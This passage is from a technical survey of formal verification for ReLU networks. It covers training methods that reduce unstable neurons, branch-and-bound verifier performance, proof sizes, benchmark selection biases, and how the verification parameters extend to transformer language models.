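| 10^−6 | 326 | × 0.133 | +15 points | × 1.089 | × 0.208 |
| 10^−5 | 352 | × 0.052 | +12 points | × 0.817 | × 0.109 |
| 10^−4 | 358 | × 0.024 | +22 points | × 0.463 | × 0.059 |
| 10^−3 | 349 | × 0.009 | +38 points | × 0.283 | × 0.028 |

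The time ratios include only problems that the solver finished both with and without L1, so they exclude those it finished only with L1. At λ = 10^−7, the solve time already falls by 72% although the number of linear regions hardly changes. Tighter bounds and more stable neurons are therefore a likelier explanation for the speedup than a simpler function, at least for small λ.

Large values of λ made the networks less accurate, especially on the most irregular of the three functions, but moderate values sometimes improved accuracy on test data. Tsay trained similar networks and found that, with five hidden layers, λ = 10^−4 multiplied the mean squared test error by 33 on average. It therefore makes sense to start with a very small λ and raise it only if verification is still too slow.

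Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, has the opposite effect. Plate and colleagues found that a dropout rate of 10% about quadrupled the number of linear regions, lowered the share of stable neurons by 20 percentage points and made solve times 5.8 times as long.

### Pruning weights and ReLUs

Xiao and colleagues then set every weight below 0.001 in absolute value to zero. The number of unstable neurons stayed almost the same, but the mean solve time halved, and the time to set up the MILP fell from 79 to 19 seconds. This fits the expectation that sparsity makes each linear program faster to solve without reducing the number of cases.

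Heavier pruning can speed up verification more. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, trained a network with four inputs and three hidden layers of 50 neurons to decide whether an operating point of a small power grid is safe. They gradually removed 80% of the weights, retraining as they went. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 97.8%, and the average time to find the largest box around an operating point in which the classification stays the same fell from 5.5 to 0.3 seconds. The speed-up could come from smaller linear programs, tighter bounds or both.

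ReLU pruning removes the max operation from neurons that are almost always active or almost always inactive. If a ReLU is active on fewer than 10% of the training images, Xiao and colleagues replace its output with 0, and if it is inactive on fewer than 10%, they replace it with the identity. This changes the network's function slightly, but it lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points and removed almost half of the remaining unstable neurons.

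### A penalty on unstable neurons

The fourth method adds a term to the loss for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + l·u),

where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's weighted sum. If the neuron is stable, l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If the neuron is unstable, the product is negative, and the penalty rises towards 1 as the bounds move away from zero. In the table below, the slope is the rate at which the penalty falls as l·u increases.

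| l | u | l·u | Penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.76 | 0.42 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.64 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | 3 | −9 | 1.00 | 0.0000004 |

Training uses the penalty's gradient, so the penalty strongly affects neurons that are already close to stable. It has almost no effect on a neuron with bounds of −3 and 3.

The bounds must be quick to compute because training recomputes them at every step. Xiao and colleagues used their improved interval bounds, or plain interval bounds when memory was short. These bounds overestimate the number of unstable neurons, so the penalty also acts on some stable ones.

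The next table compares networks trained without and with the penalty. Both kinds also had L1 regularization and the two kinds of pruning.

| Images and radius | Unstable neurons | Mean solve time (s) | Test accuracy | Images proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 91.58% → 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.41 → 1.13 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 86.45% → 89.79% |
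| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.80 → 2.78 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 77.99% → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 45.53% → 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 7.09% → 20.27% |

On MNIST, verification became 4 to 13 times faster and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. A heavier penalty at radius 0.1 cut the number of unstable neurons to 16% of the number without the penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but accuracy fell by one percentage point.

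The drawback is much larger on CIFAR-10. In the last row, the share of images proved robust nearly tripled, but the network didn't necessarily become more robust. Without the penalty, the true share of robust images is between the 7.09% that the verifier proved and the 31.28% that withstood an attack. With the penalty, it is between 20.27% and 22.74%, because the verifier found counterexamples for nearly all the other images. The penalty may therefore have reduced the network's robustness while making it much easier to determine.

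The number of unstable neurons also doesn't determine the solve time by itself. The CIFAR-10 network with 54 of them took 22 seconds per image on average, and the MNIST network with 101 took half a second.

### Penalties for the whole input box

Tsay tested several penalties on networks that replace a more computationally demanding calculation in an optimisation problem. The penalties use bounds that hold over the entire input box instead of a small box around each training point. One penalty is the average width of the bounds, u − l. Another is the average distance to stability, which is the smaller of |l| and u for an unstable neuron and 0 for a stable one. The slope of this distance doesn't vanish when the bounds are wide.

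A third penalty measures how far the lowest output allowed by the MILP's linear relaxation at a training point lies below the network's actual output there. The relaxation lets the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1.

The results below are for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons each that approximate Himmelblau's function, a smooth function with two inputs. The last column gives the mean squared test error relative to that of networks trained without a penalty, averaged over three functions.

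| Penalty | Weight in the loss | Unstable neurons (of 125) | Solve time | Relative test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 125 | over 1,800 s | 1 |
| Xiao and colleagues' penalty | 10^−2 | 122.5 | over 1,800 s | 0.95 |
| Distance to stability | 10^−3 | 53.7 | 0.74 s | 1.34 |
| Bound width | 10^−3 | 51.2 | 0.23 s | 1.75 |
| Relaxation gap | 10^−3 | 125 | 33 s | 2.17 |
| Bound width and relaxation gap | 10^−4 | 77.2 | 0.60 s | 0.89 |

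Xiao and colleagues' penalty barely reduced the number of unstable neurons. Tsay suspects the cause was a weak gradient signal, which wide bounds over a whole input box would produce. However, the test error stayed within 10% of the baseline at every penalty weight tried, so a larger weight might have reduced the number further.

In a network with five inputs and 250 hidden neurons, the combined penalty at 10^−4 left 88 hidden neurons unstable and cut the solve time from over 1,800 seconds to half a second. Training with this penalty is slow because each step involves solving linear programs. In networks with five hidden layers, it took about ten times as long as training without a penalty, compared with about two to three times for the width and distance penalties.

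Tsay also mentions work by Liu and colleagues that uses input-convex networks. Linear programming can find the smallest output of such a network, so proving a lower bound on the output doesn't require splitting into cases. However, these networks can only represent convex functions.

### Training on interval bounds

Certified training builds the bounds into the main loss. The basic form, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes intervals for the output scores over a box around the image at each training step. It then computes the loss using the lower bound of the correct class's score and the upper bound of every other class's score.

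This favours inactive neurons. If a neuron's weighted sum lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and 1. Lowering the bias by 1 makes the neuron stably inactive and shrinks the output interval to a single point. Raising the bias by 1 instead makes the neuron stably active but doubles the width of that interval.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measured how close the interval bounds of such networks come to the best possible bounds, on a scale where 1 means exact. In a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, this tightness increased with the training radius and reached 0.98. However, the restriction on the weights also reduces the networks' accuracy.

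Newer methods therefore use intervals less strictly:

- SABR searches for a damaging input with an attack and computes intervals only over a small box around it.
- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- MTL-IBP minimises (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_IBP, a weighted average of the losses from adversarial and interval training.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) keeps the interval term of this average and replaces the attack term with a distillation loss on the output scores.

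*Certified Training* (2022), which introduced SABR, compared the number of unstable neurons, k, over the full perturbation box. The SABR network had about three times as many as the IBP network and a twentieth as many as the adversarially trained one. IBP therefore reduced k by a factor of about 60 compared with adversarial training.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the main methods with the same architecture and carefully tuned settings, and confirmed that certified networks have fewer active neurons. A neuron that is inactive on an image may still become active on a nearby one, so the number of active neurons does not show how many are unstable. In the table, each pair gives the accuracy on unperturbed images and the share of images proved robust.

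| Images and radius | Standard training, accuracy | Adversarial training, accuracy | IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 98.87% / 98.26% | 99.18% / 98.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.54% / 93.80% | 98.74% / 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 78.82% / 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
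| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

For the adversarially trained networks, the verifier could not prove robustness on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The certified networks have far higher proved accuracy than those of Xiao and colleagues (for example, 64% compared with 46% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255), although a different architecture and a newer verifier account for some of the difference.

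The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the images and the radius. Compared with standard training, MTL-IBP loses 0.3 and 0.8 points on MNIST, 12 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 37 points at 8/255 and 12 points on TinyImageNet. It can also reduce apparent robustness. At 2/255, 68% of the images withstood attack with MTL-IBP, compared with 72% with adversarial training.

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) links this loss to unstable neurons, each of which loosens the bounds used in training. More neurons tend to be unstable when there are many linear regions or when training points lie close to the decision boundary. The loss is therefore likely to be largest on tasks that need a complicated boundary close to the data.

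### Near the training data or everywhere

The stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues and the interval loss both use boxes around training images. Xiao and colleagues averaged their counts over 10,000 test images, so the benefit extends to new images of the same kind. It may not extend to unusual inputs or larger boxes. For example, a neuron that is active around every picture of a 3 and inactive around every picture of a 7 is unstable on any set that contains pictures of both.

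Some unstable neurons are unavoidable in a query that covers the whole input space. A network with k unstable neurons has at most 2^k affine pieces, so a function with a million pieces needs at least 20 unstable neurons. A robustness query around one image has no such minimum, because an affine function may approximate the network well enough within a small box.

ReLU pruning reduces k for every query, since the replaced neurons no longer have two phases. L1 regularization also has an effect beyond the training data. In the networks of Plate and colleagues, which have only two inputs, it increased the number of neurons that are stable over the whole input box. In image classifiers, Serra and colleagues found that it made only about a fifth of the neurons removable for all possible images without a loss of accuracy.

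Tsay's penalties directly target the whole box and roughly halve k there. But his counts rely on interval bounds, so part of the reduction may come from tighter intervals rather than from neurons actually becoming stable.

### Effects on treewidth

None of these methods is designed to produce a small treewidth, and nobody seems to have measured treewidth before and after such training. Stability penalties and interval training don't set weights to zero, so they leave the interaction graph of the whole network unchanged.

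A verifier can still shrink the graph for a single query by deleting the stably inactive neurons. If 900 of the 1,000 neurons in each of two dense hidden layers are stably inactive, the lower bound on the treewidth, which is 2n − 1 for layers of n neurons, falls from 1,999 to 199.

Substituting out the stably active neurons can increase the treewidth. Suppose a neuron has ten stably active direct inputs, and each of these has ten separate inputs of its own. The treewidth of this part is 10, but after the substitution the neuron has 100 direct inputs and the treewidth is 100. A verifier that uses treewidth should therefore keep such neurons in the graph.

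L1 regularization and pruning remove edges, but treewidth falls much more slowly than the number of weights. In the power-grid network of Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, pruning left about ten weights per neuron between layers of 50 neurons. If the remaining connections are spread as evenly as in the best expanders, the connection graph between two such layers still has a treewidth of at least 28, compared with 50 before pruning.

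## Comparing the proven bounds with what verifiers do

The table calculates each proven running time for three examples and compares it with the reported running times of verifiers. The first column covers the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with sizes from *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*. M_256x6 is an ordinary MNIST classifier that Zhong and colleagues used in their tests. The third example is an MNIST classifier that Xiao and colleagues trained with a penalty on unstable neurons.

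| | ACAS Xu | M_256x6 | MNIST, stability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Safety of the advisories | Robustness around about 30 images | Robustness, each pixel changes by up to 0.1 |
| Input dimension d | 5 | 784 | 784 |
| ReLUs | 300 (six layers of 50) | 1,536 | 4,804 |
| Unstable neurons k | at most 300 | 155 to 992 on average | 101 on average |
| Treewidth | 99 | 1,039 | at least 1,667 before pruning |
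| Largest fan-in | 50 | 784 | 1,568 before pruning |
| Limit on linear regions | 2 × 10^38 | 10^462 | over 10^1,200 |
| Phase combinations, 2^k | up to 2 × 10^90 | 5 × 10^46 to 4 × 10^298 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Reported result | 186 of 186 queries settled, at most 900 s each | 78 of 90 settled on similar networks, at most 900 s each | 0.49 s per image on average |

There seem to be no published counts of unstable neurons for ACAS Xu, so the table uses the total number of ReLUs. The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that each convolution halves the image's height and width. The 90 queries in the middle column concern three fully connected MNIST networks with up to about 1,500 ReLUs, the largest of which may be M_256x6.

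Treewidth and fan-in add no guarantee, because exact verification is NP-hard even when treewidth is 7 or fan-in is 2. The other two parameters guarantee only that the verifier finishes eventually. For ACAS Xu, the simple form of the enumeration bound, n^((ℓ−1)d), gives 50^30, or about 10^51, regions, and the sharper form in the table still gives 2 × 10^38.

Two verifiers nevertheless settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries on a machine with 64 processor cores and a graphics card. At one millisecond per linear program, 64 cores can solve about 58 million programs in 900 seconds. The smaller of the two bounds is about 3 × 10^30 times that number, so neither bound explains the speed. The mismatch remains for a network trained for stability. Checking 2^101 combinations at one millisecond each would take one core about 8 × 10^19 years, but the average query on that network took half a second.

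### Branch and bound

Instead of listing all the cases in advance, most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a query only where the bounds are too loose to settle it:

1. Replace each unstable ReLU with linear constraints and compute the largest output that these constraints allow. If it meets the requirement, this part of the query is finished.
2. Otherwise, run the network on the input at which the relaxed output is largest. If the real output violates the requirement, report a counterexample.
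3. If it doesn't, choose an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one where it is active and one where it is inactive.
4. Treat each subproblem in the same way until none are left.

Once every unstable neuron in a subproblem has a fixed phase, the linear program is exact, so the search always ends. The subproblems form a tree whose leaves are the subproblems that need no further splitting.

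The max network shows how the tree can change with the requirement while the number of unstable neurons stays at 1. With x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 3, only h₁ is unstable, and its weighted sum lies between −3 and 1. The straight-line bound gives h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 3)/4, so the output is at most (x₁ + 3x₂ + 3)/4, which reaches 3.5 at the input (2, 3). If the output limit is 3.5, this first bound proves the requirement without splitting. If the limit is 3, the verifier has to split h₁, which gives the two cases of the hand proof. If the limit is 2.5, the input (2, 3) is already a counterexample, because the network's output there is 3.

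The earlier network with five hidden neurons has two unstable neurons, and so four combinations of phases. Its output is x₁ − x₂ + 3 − a₁ + b₂, and the straight-line bound for b₂ is a₁/2. The output is therefore at most x₁ − x₂ + 3, which never exceeds 5, so a verifier can prove y ≤ 5.5 without splitting.

A verifier can also split the set of inputs, for example by cutting the range of one input in half. α,β-CROWN does this when a network has few inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into 16 intervals gives about a million boxes, but halving each of 784 pixel ranges gives 2^784. The bounds become exact as the boxes shrink, so the search ends if the largest output differs from the limit.

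The size of the tree depends mostly on how soon the bounds settle each branch. A tree with D splits on every path has 2^D leaves, but fixing one neuron's phase often makes others stable, which shortens the paths. If each split stabilised nine more neurons, 300 unstable neurons would allow at most 30 splits on a path and about a billion leaves, compared with about 10^90 if splits stabilised no other neurons. The choice of neuron also matters, because splitting one that hardly affects the output doubles the number of subproblems without tightening the bounds much.

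### How large the trees are

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the verifier Marabou that records a proof for a separate program to check. The proof reproduces the search tree, so its size is an indirect measure of the tree's size. Each leaf has a vector of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. Suppose the output is h₂ + 2h₃ and a counterexample needs an output of at most −1. Adding h₂ ≥ 0 to twice h₃ ≥ 0 shows that the output is at least 0, which rules out a counterexample.

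The proof also contains lemmas, which are tighter bounds that the verifier derived along the way, each with its own vector. Many are unnecessary, so Isac and colleagues trace which lemmas each leaf depends on, directly or through other lemmas, and delete the rest. They then use the slack in the remaining steps to remove more lemmas. If a contradiction requires a negative number and the calculation gives −2, the proof still works without a lemma that contributes only −1.

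On ACAS Xu, tracing alone reduced the average proof from 302,021 vectors to 59,231, and using the slack reduced it further to 52,890. The average time to check a proof fell from 66 to 8 seconds. Verification became about 11% slower, since the verifier still has to carry out the whole search, but deleting lemmas during the search saved memory. With tracing, the number of queries that exceeded the 16 GB limit fell from 57 of 180 to zero, and the number solved rose from 123 to 151.

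Minimization never removes leaves, so a minimized proof's size is an upper limit on its number of leaves. The next table gives average proof sizes for only the safe queries that every version of the verifier solved. The times also include queries with counterexamples.

| Benchmark | ReLUs | Vectors before minimization | Vectors after (limit on leaves) | Original verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
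| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 266 s |
| Cersyve | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 87 s |
| CORA (MNIST) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,278 s |
| safeNLP | 128 | 55,067 | 10,063 | 15 s |

A full binary tree with 52,890 leaves would be less than 16 levels deep, although the ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs. The number of leaves is also far below the estimate of 2 × 10^10 linear regions for random weights. That estimate counts regions across the whole input space, which is more than a single query has to cover. One leaf can also cover many regions, because a single linear bound holds for all of them.

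The CORA network has almost six times as many ReLUs as an ACAS Xu network, but its proofs have about a sixth as many leaves. The CORA queries are easier than the original benchmark's in one respect, because Isac and colleagues split each query into nine, one for each wrong label. Verification still took almost five times as long as for ACAS Xu, so the number of leaves alone doesn't determine the running time.

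The same is true of input splitting. Zhou and colleagues cut away parts of each box that need no further search, using linear bounds the verifier has already computed. For a set of controller queries, Wizwand's aggregator page *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP* lists 142 million subproblems for α,β-CROWN and 5.3 million with the most thorough form of this method, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP* shows that subproblems fell from 4.4 to 2.1 million, but the time rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds because each subproblem took longer. It is unclear whether the counts are totals or averages, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for judging the size of a single tree.

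### Neurons that become stable during the search

VeriStable, the verifier from *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, looks for neurons that have become stable in a subproblem. It adds the phases already fixed there to a mixed-integer program, then uses the program to tighten the bounds of up to 64 undecided neurons, starting with those that have a bound close to zero. If a neuron turns out to be stable, VeriStable doesn't need to split on it anywhere below that subproblem in the search tree.

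VeriStable also uses techniques from solvers for Boolean formulas (SAT solvers). When a combination of phases leads to a contradiction, it records a clause that rules out the same conflict elsewhere. It works on many subproblems in parallel. If the search grows too large, it restarts with a different order of splits but keeps the clauses.

The paper tested these techniques on 51 hard robustness queries for MNIST networks with about 700 to 5,100 neurons. The baseline is NeuralSAT, the verifier that VeriStable extends. The mean times appear to count each timeout as the full 900 seconds.

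| Version | Queries solved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| Stabilisation | 6 | 833 s |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 s |
| Stabilisation and parallel search | 38 | 431 s |
| All three, with restarts | 48 | 330 s |

Stabilisation alone solved only two more queries than the baseline, but adding it to parallel search solved 24 more. When the tree is narrower, parallel search can cover a larger share of it at each step. Each attempt stabilised a small percentage of the neurons on average, but this varied widely. Stabilisation worked best near the top of the tree, where settling a neuron's phase removes the most later cases.

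### A small set of decisive neurons

These results suggest that a few neurons might determine the answers to most queries. SAT researchers call such a set a backdoor. Williams, Gomes and Selman introduced the concept in 2003 to explain why solvers can handle formulas with many thousands of variables. A set of variables is a strong backdoor if, for every assignment of true and false to them, a fast method can solve the remaining formula.

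The definition carries over to ReLU networks if we choose a fast bounding method, such as the linear relaxation in branch and bound. A set of unstable neurons is then a backdoor for a query if the method settles the subproblem for every combination of their phases. If the smallest backdoor has b neurons and the verifier is given this backdoor, verification takes at most 2^b·poly(N) time. The set of all k unstable neurons is always a backdoor, so b is at most k and may be much smaller. In the max network, b is 0 for an output limit of 3.5 and 1 for a limit of 3.

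Backdoors are hard to find. To check that a proposed set is a backdoor, a verifier has to settle all 2^b subproblems, which already answers the query. Trying every possible set with 300 unstable neurons and b = 16 would mean checking about 10^26 sets and settling 10^31 subproblems, compared with 65,536 subproblems for a known backdoor. For SAT, Szeider proved in 2005 that finding small backdoors for the standard simplification rules is W[P]-complete, so an algorithm that is FPT in b is unlikely. No corresponding result seems to exist for ReLU networks.

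The measured proofs don't show that small backdoors exist, either. A tree with about 50,000 leaves could split the same 16 neurons on every path, or it could split different neurons on different paths and use all 300 in total. Counts of the distinct neurons that verifiers split would help distinguish these possibilities, but none seem to have been published.

A small tree doesn't require a small backdoor. Suppose each split settles one of its two subproblems immediately and only the other needs another split. After 50 splits on different neurons, the tree has 51 leaves. If all 50 neurons are necessary, the guarantee based on b would allow 2^50 subproblems, or about 10^15. The number of leaves in the smallest possible tree is therefore a better measure of difficulty than b, but it is no easier to compute in advance.

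A method that Knuth described in 1975 for search trees in general can estimate the size of the tree that a particular verifier will build. The method follows one path from the top, choosing between the two subproblems at random at each split, until it reaches a leaf. If the path has D splits, the estimate is 2^D leaves, and the expected value of this estimate is the true number of leaves. For example, three paths with 10, 12 and 14 splits give an average of about 7,200 leaves. The estimate can be far too low if the tree has a few very deep branches that the sample misses, and the method assumes that the verifier chooses its splits by a fixed rule. Still, for someone with a trained network and a set of queries, a few dozen such paths are likely to be more informative than the values of d, k and the treewidth.

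### Which queries the benchmarks contain

All these measurements depend on which queries the researchers kept. The VeriStable study started with 608 queries, each a combination of a network and a property. The researchers removed every query that α,β-CROWN or another verifier, MN-BaB, could settle within 200 seconds, which was about 85% of them and left 90. They then excluded the 39 that no verifier had solved, about 6% of the original set, which left the 51 hard queries. The first step puts α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB at a disadvantage in the comparison, since it discards the queries they are best at.

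The proof sizes have the opposite bias, so the true average tree is probably larger than the table shows. Isac and colleagues averaged only over queries that every version of their verifier solved, which for ACAS Xu excludes the 57 queries that ran out of memory. From the verification competition, they used only benchmarks on which proof-producing Marabou scales reasonably well.

The competition also selects queries. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the others go into an extended track. The people who propose a benchmark set its time limits, which may add up to at most six hours, or 3.6 minutes per query on average if there are 100 queries. In 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and speed earned no bonus, so the ranking mostly reflects how many queries a verifier settled within the time limits. Ladner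 and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third.

Each verifier's developers also choose its settings. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had to fix these settings before the final test sets became public. This makes it harder to tune settings for individual queries, but developers can still tailor them to a whole family of networks.

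Difficulty also depends on the verifier. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, compared results from the 2022 competition. On fully connected networks, nnenum and PeregriNN were both competitive, but each solved many queries that the other didn't. No parameter of the network alone can explain this difference, but a backdoor or a tree size could, because both depend on the bounding method.

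The proven bounds also assume exact arithmetic, whereas most verifiers use floating-point numbers and can make rounding errors. For 2026, the competition's organisers tightened their check of counterexamples. The input must now satisfy the query exactly, but a verifier loses no points if the output misses its condition by up to 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary can be valid or invalid depending on how a computer evaluates the network. A proof that a separate program checks gives more assurance, but producing one limits which queries are feasible, as the memory failures show.

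Froese and colleagues are cautious about finding a structural explanation. They write that one would need very specific assumptions about a network's structure to guarantee that it has few regions and that a verifier can list them easily. They find it unclear which assumptions would be natural and whether networks trained on real data satisfy them. Their alternatives are to train networks for efficient verification or to use special architectures, such as input-convex networks.

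The measured proofs suggest that fast verification may not require a network to have few regions. Branch and bound can be fast on a network with billions of regions if its bounds rule out counterexamples in most of them at once. To explain this speed, a theorem would have to identify a property of trained weights that keeps linear relaxations tight after a few splits. It would also have to provide a test for that property that takes less time than verification.

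## How the parameters carry over to language models

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. Each layer then updates these vectors in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward step passes each vector through a small network with one hidden layer. Both steps add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so each token has a running total, called the residual stream.

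An attention head computes a query vector for the token it updates, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and each earlier one. The score s_j of token j is the dot product of the query and token j's key. The head outputs an average of the values, with weights proportional to e^(s_j). This weighting is called softmax.

### Changing vectors or changing words

If a query lets every coordinate of every embedding vary, the input dimension d is the number of tokens times the embedding size. For 100 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, d = 409,600, compared with 150,528 for whole images in the VGGNet16 benchmark.

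The rank of the first layer doesn't reduce this much. Ataei (2026) points out in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that each attention head in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 768-dimensional embeddings, reads its tokens through a subspace of only 192 dimensions. But each layer has 12 heads, which together can read all 768 dimensions, and the residual stream carries the whole embedding to later layers anyway.

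Someone who types a prompt can change only its words. If they can replace each of t tokens with any of V tokens, there are V^t allowed inputs, and running the model on all of them answers the query exactly, whatever the architecture. The table uses a vocabulary of 50,000 and an optimistic one millisecond per run.

| Replaceable tokens t | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 29 days |
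| 3 | 1.25 × 10^14 | about 4,000 years |

These figures are for fixed positions. If any two of 100 tokens may change, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and the time for t = 2 rises to about 390 years. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of sequences as about 10^90 for 20 free tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000.

Verification is therefore in XP with respect to t. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a sound verifier that can run the model but not inspect it needs on the order of one run per allowed input in the worst case.

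Access to the weights doesn't help much in the worst case either, because a small transformer can contain the clique network of Froese and colleagues. The vocabulary has one token per graph node, and each token's embedding holds the node's label in the coordinate for the node's colour. An attention head that weights all t tokens equally outputs the selected labels divided by t. A feed-forward layer of ReLUs can undo the division and compute the penalty and edge functions. If two tokens have the same colour, some other colour is missing, and its penalty function contributes nothing. Verification is therefore W[1]-hard in t for transformers without layer normalisation (a step that rescales each vector), and under ETH the exponent of the running time has to grow in proportion to t.

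### Neurons and heads without phases

The bound of 2^k linear programs requires the network to be affine once every ReLU's phase is fixed. Many language models use smooth activations such as GELU, which resembles a ReLU far from zero but is not linear on any interval. Splitting its input range into shorter intervals tightens the linear bounds but never makes them exact. For networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, no one knows whether any algorithm can settle every query. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that this question is equivalent to an open problem in logic, whether real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable.

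Using ReLUs in the feed-forward layers would not reduce a transformer to a finite list of affine cases, because attention is not piecewise affine. Softmax is a smooth nonlinear function, and each attention score is a dot product of two vectors that may both vary with the input.

The products are the harder part. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that if a verifier knows each token's value and an interval for each score, the output is largest when the tokens with the highest values have their highest possible scores and all the others have their lowest. With K tokens sorted by value, that leaves K + 1 candidates to check. If the embeddings vary instead of the scores, finding the largest output is NP-hard, even for one head and two tokens whose embeddings range over boxes, with one of the tokens supplying the query. Ataei proves this by encoding the maximum cut problem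 in the score.

If the query vector is fixed, the exact worst case is easy to compute again. Let h_j be the value of token j in the direction of interest. The head's output in that direction is

Σ e^(s_j)·h_j / Σ e^(s_j),

which exceeds a number λ exactly when Σ e^(s_j)·(h_j − λ) is positive. Each term depends on only one token, so a verifier can maximise the terms separately and find the largest possible output by trying different values of λ. With 100 tokens and ten listed candidates for each, there are 10^100 inputs, but testing one λ requires only 1,000 terms. If the token that supplies the query also has ten candidates, the verifier repeats the calculation for each of them.

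Ataei also tested approximate certificates on every head of GPT-2 small, one head at a time. Exact results for single heads don't combine into a result for the whole model. After the first layer, each token's vector depends on all earlier tokens, so the terms no longer vary independently. The clique transformer's head is easy to verify because it gives all tokens equal weight, but adding a single ReLU layer after it makes verification hard.

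### Activation sparsity

Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that output zero or almost zero on a given token, and it may be high in the feed-forward layers of a language model. It describes one input at a time, whereas a stable neuron has to keep its phase on every allowed input. Suppose a layer has 1,000 ReLUs and each text activates 50 of them, so activation sparsity is 95%. All 1,000 are still unstable if the allowed inputs include twenty texts that activate non-overlapping sets of neurons.

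Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, explain that methods based on exact zeros don't apply directly to current models. They therefore studied how well models tolerate sparser activations and found that larger models have more potential for sparsity. But setting small activations to zero introduces an error that a proof about the original model would have to bound.

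Some models do produce exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) measured the mean and minimum share of zeros in each layer of Nemotron-H-8B, which squares its ReLU outputs, over 256 batches of text. Estimating k would require knowing at least whether the same neurons are zero every time, which these figures do not measure. Squaring can also round very small activations down to zero, adding zeros that the ReLUs did not produce. Even with all phases fixed, the active neurons would compute squares, so the remaining problems would not be linear programs.

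There seem to be no published counts of unstable neurons for a large language model. The count would probably be very large, because the same neuron can be in a different phase at each token. A ReLU model with 32 layers of 16,384 feed-forward neurons has about 52 million phases to determine on a 100-token text. If 99.9% of them were stable, k would still be about 52,000.

### Attention and the residual stream in the interaction graph

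In a dense model, an attention head's output for the last token depends on every coordinate of every token. With 100 tokens of 4,096 coordinates each, the fan-in is 409,600, and the treewidth is at least as large. Quantizing the model to 256 values per neuron would make dynamic programming possible in principle, but the tables could have 256^409,601 entries.

Removing weights doesn't remove the connections between tokens, because a head uses the same weights at every position. Even if only one head is left and it reads a single coordinate of each token, each token still attends to all the earlier ones. Contracting each token's vertices into one therefore gives a complete graph on T vertices. The treewidth of the original graph is then at least T − 1, even with so few nonzero weights, and splitting the sums into running totals doesn't change this.

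The residual stream also connects the layers, because it copies each coordinate from one layer to the next and every layer can read it and add to it. Contracting all the copies of a coordinate into one vertex produces a graph that contains the connections of every layer. If each of 20 layers links a coordinate to five others, the merged vertex can have 100 neighbours. A stack of very sparse layers can therefore have a large treewidth.

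### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with most weights held at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited the activations so that about one in four is nonzero.

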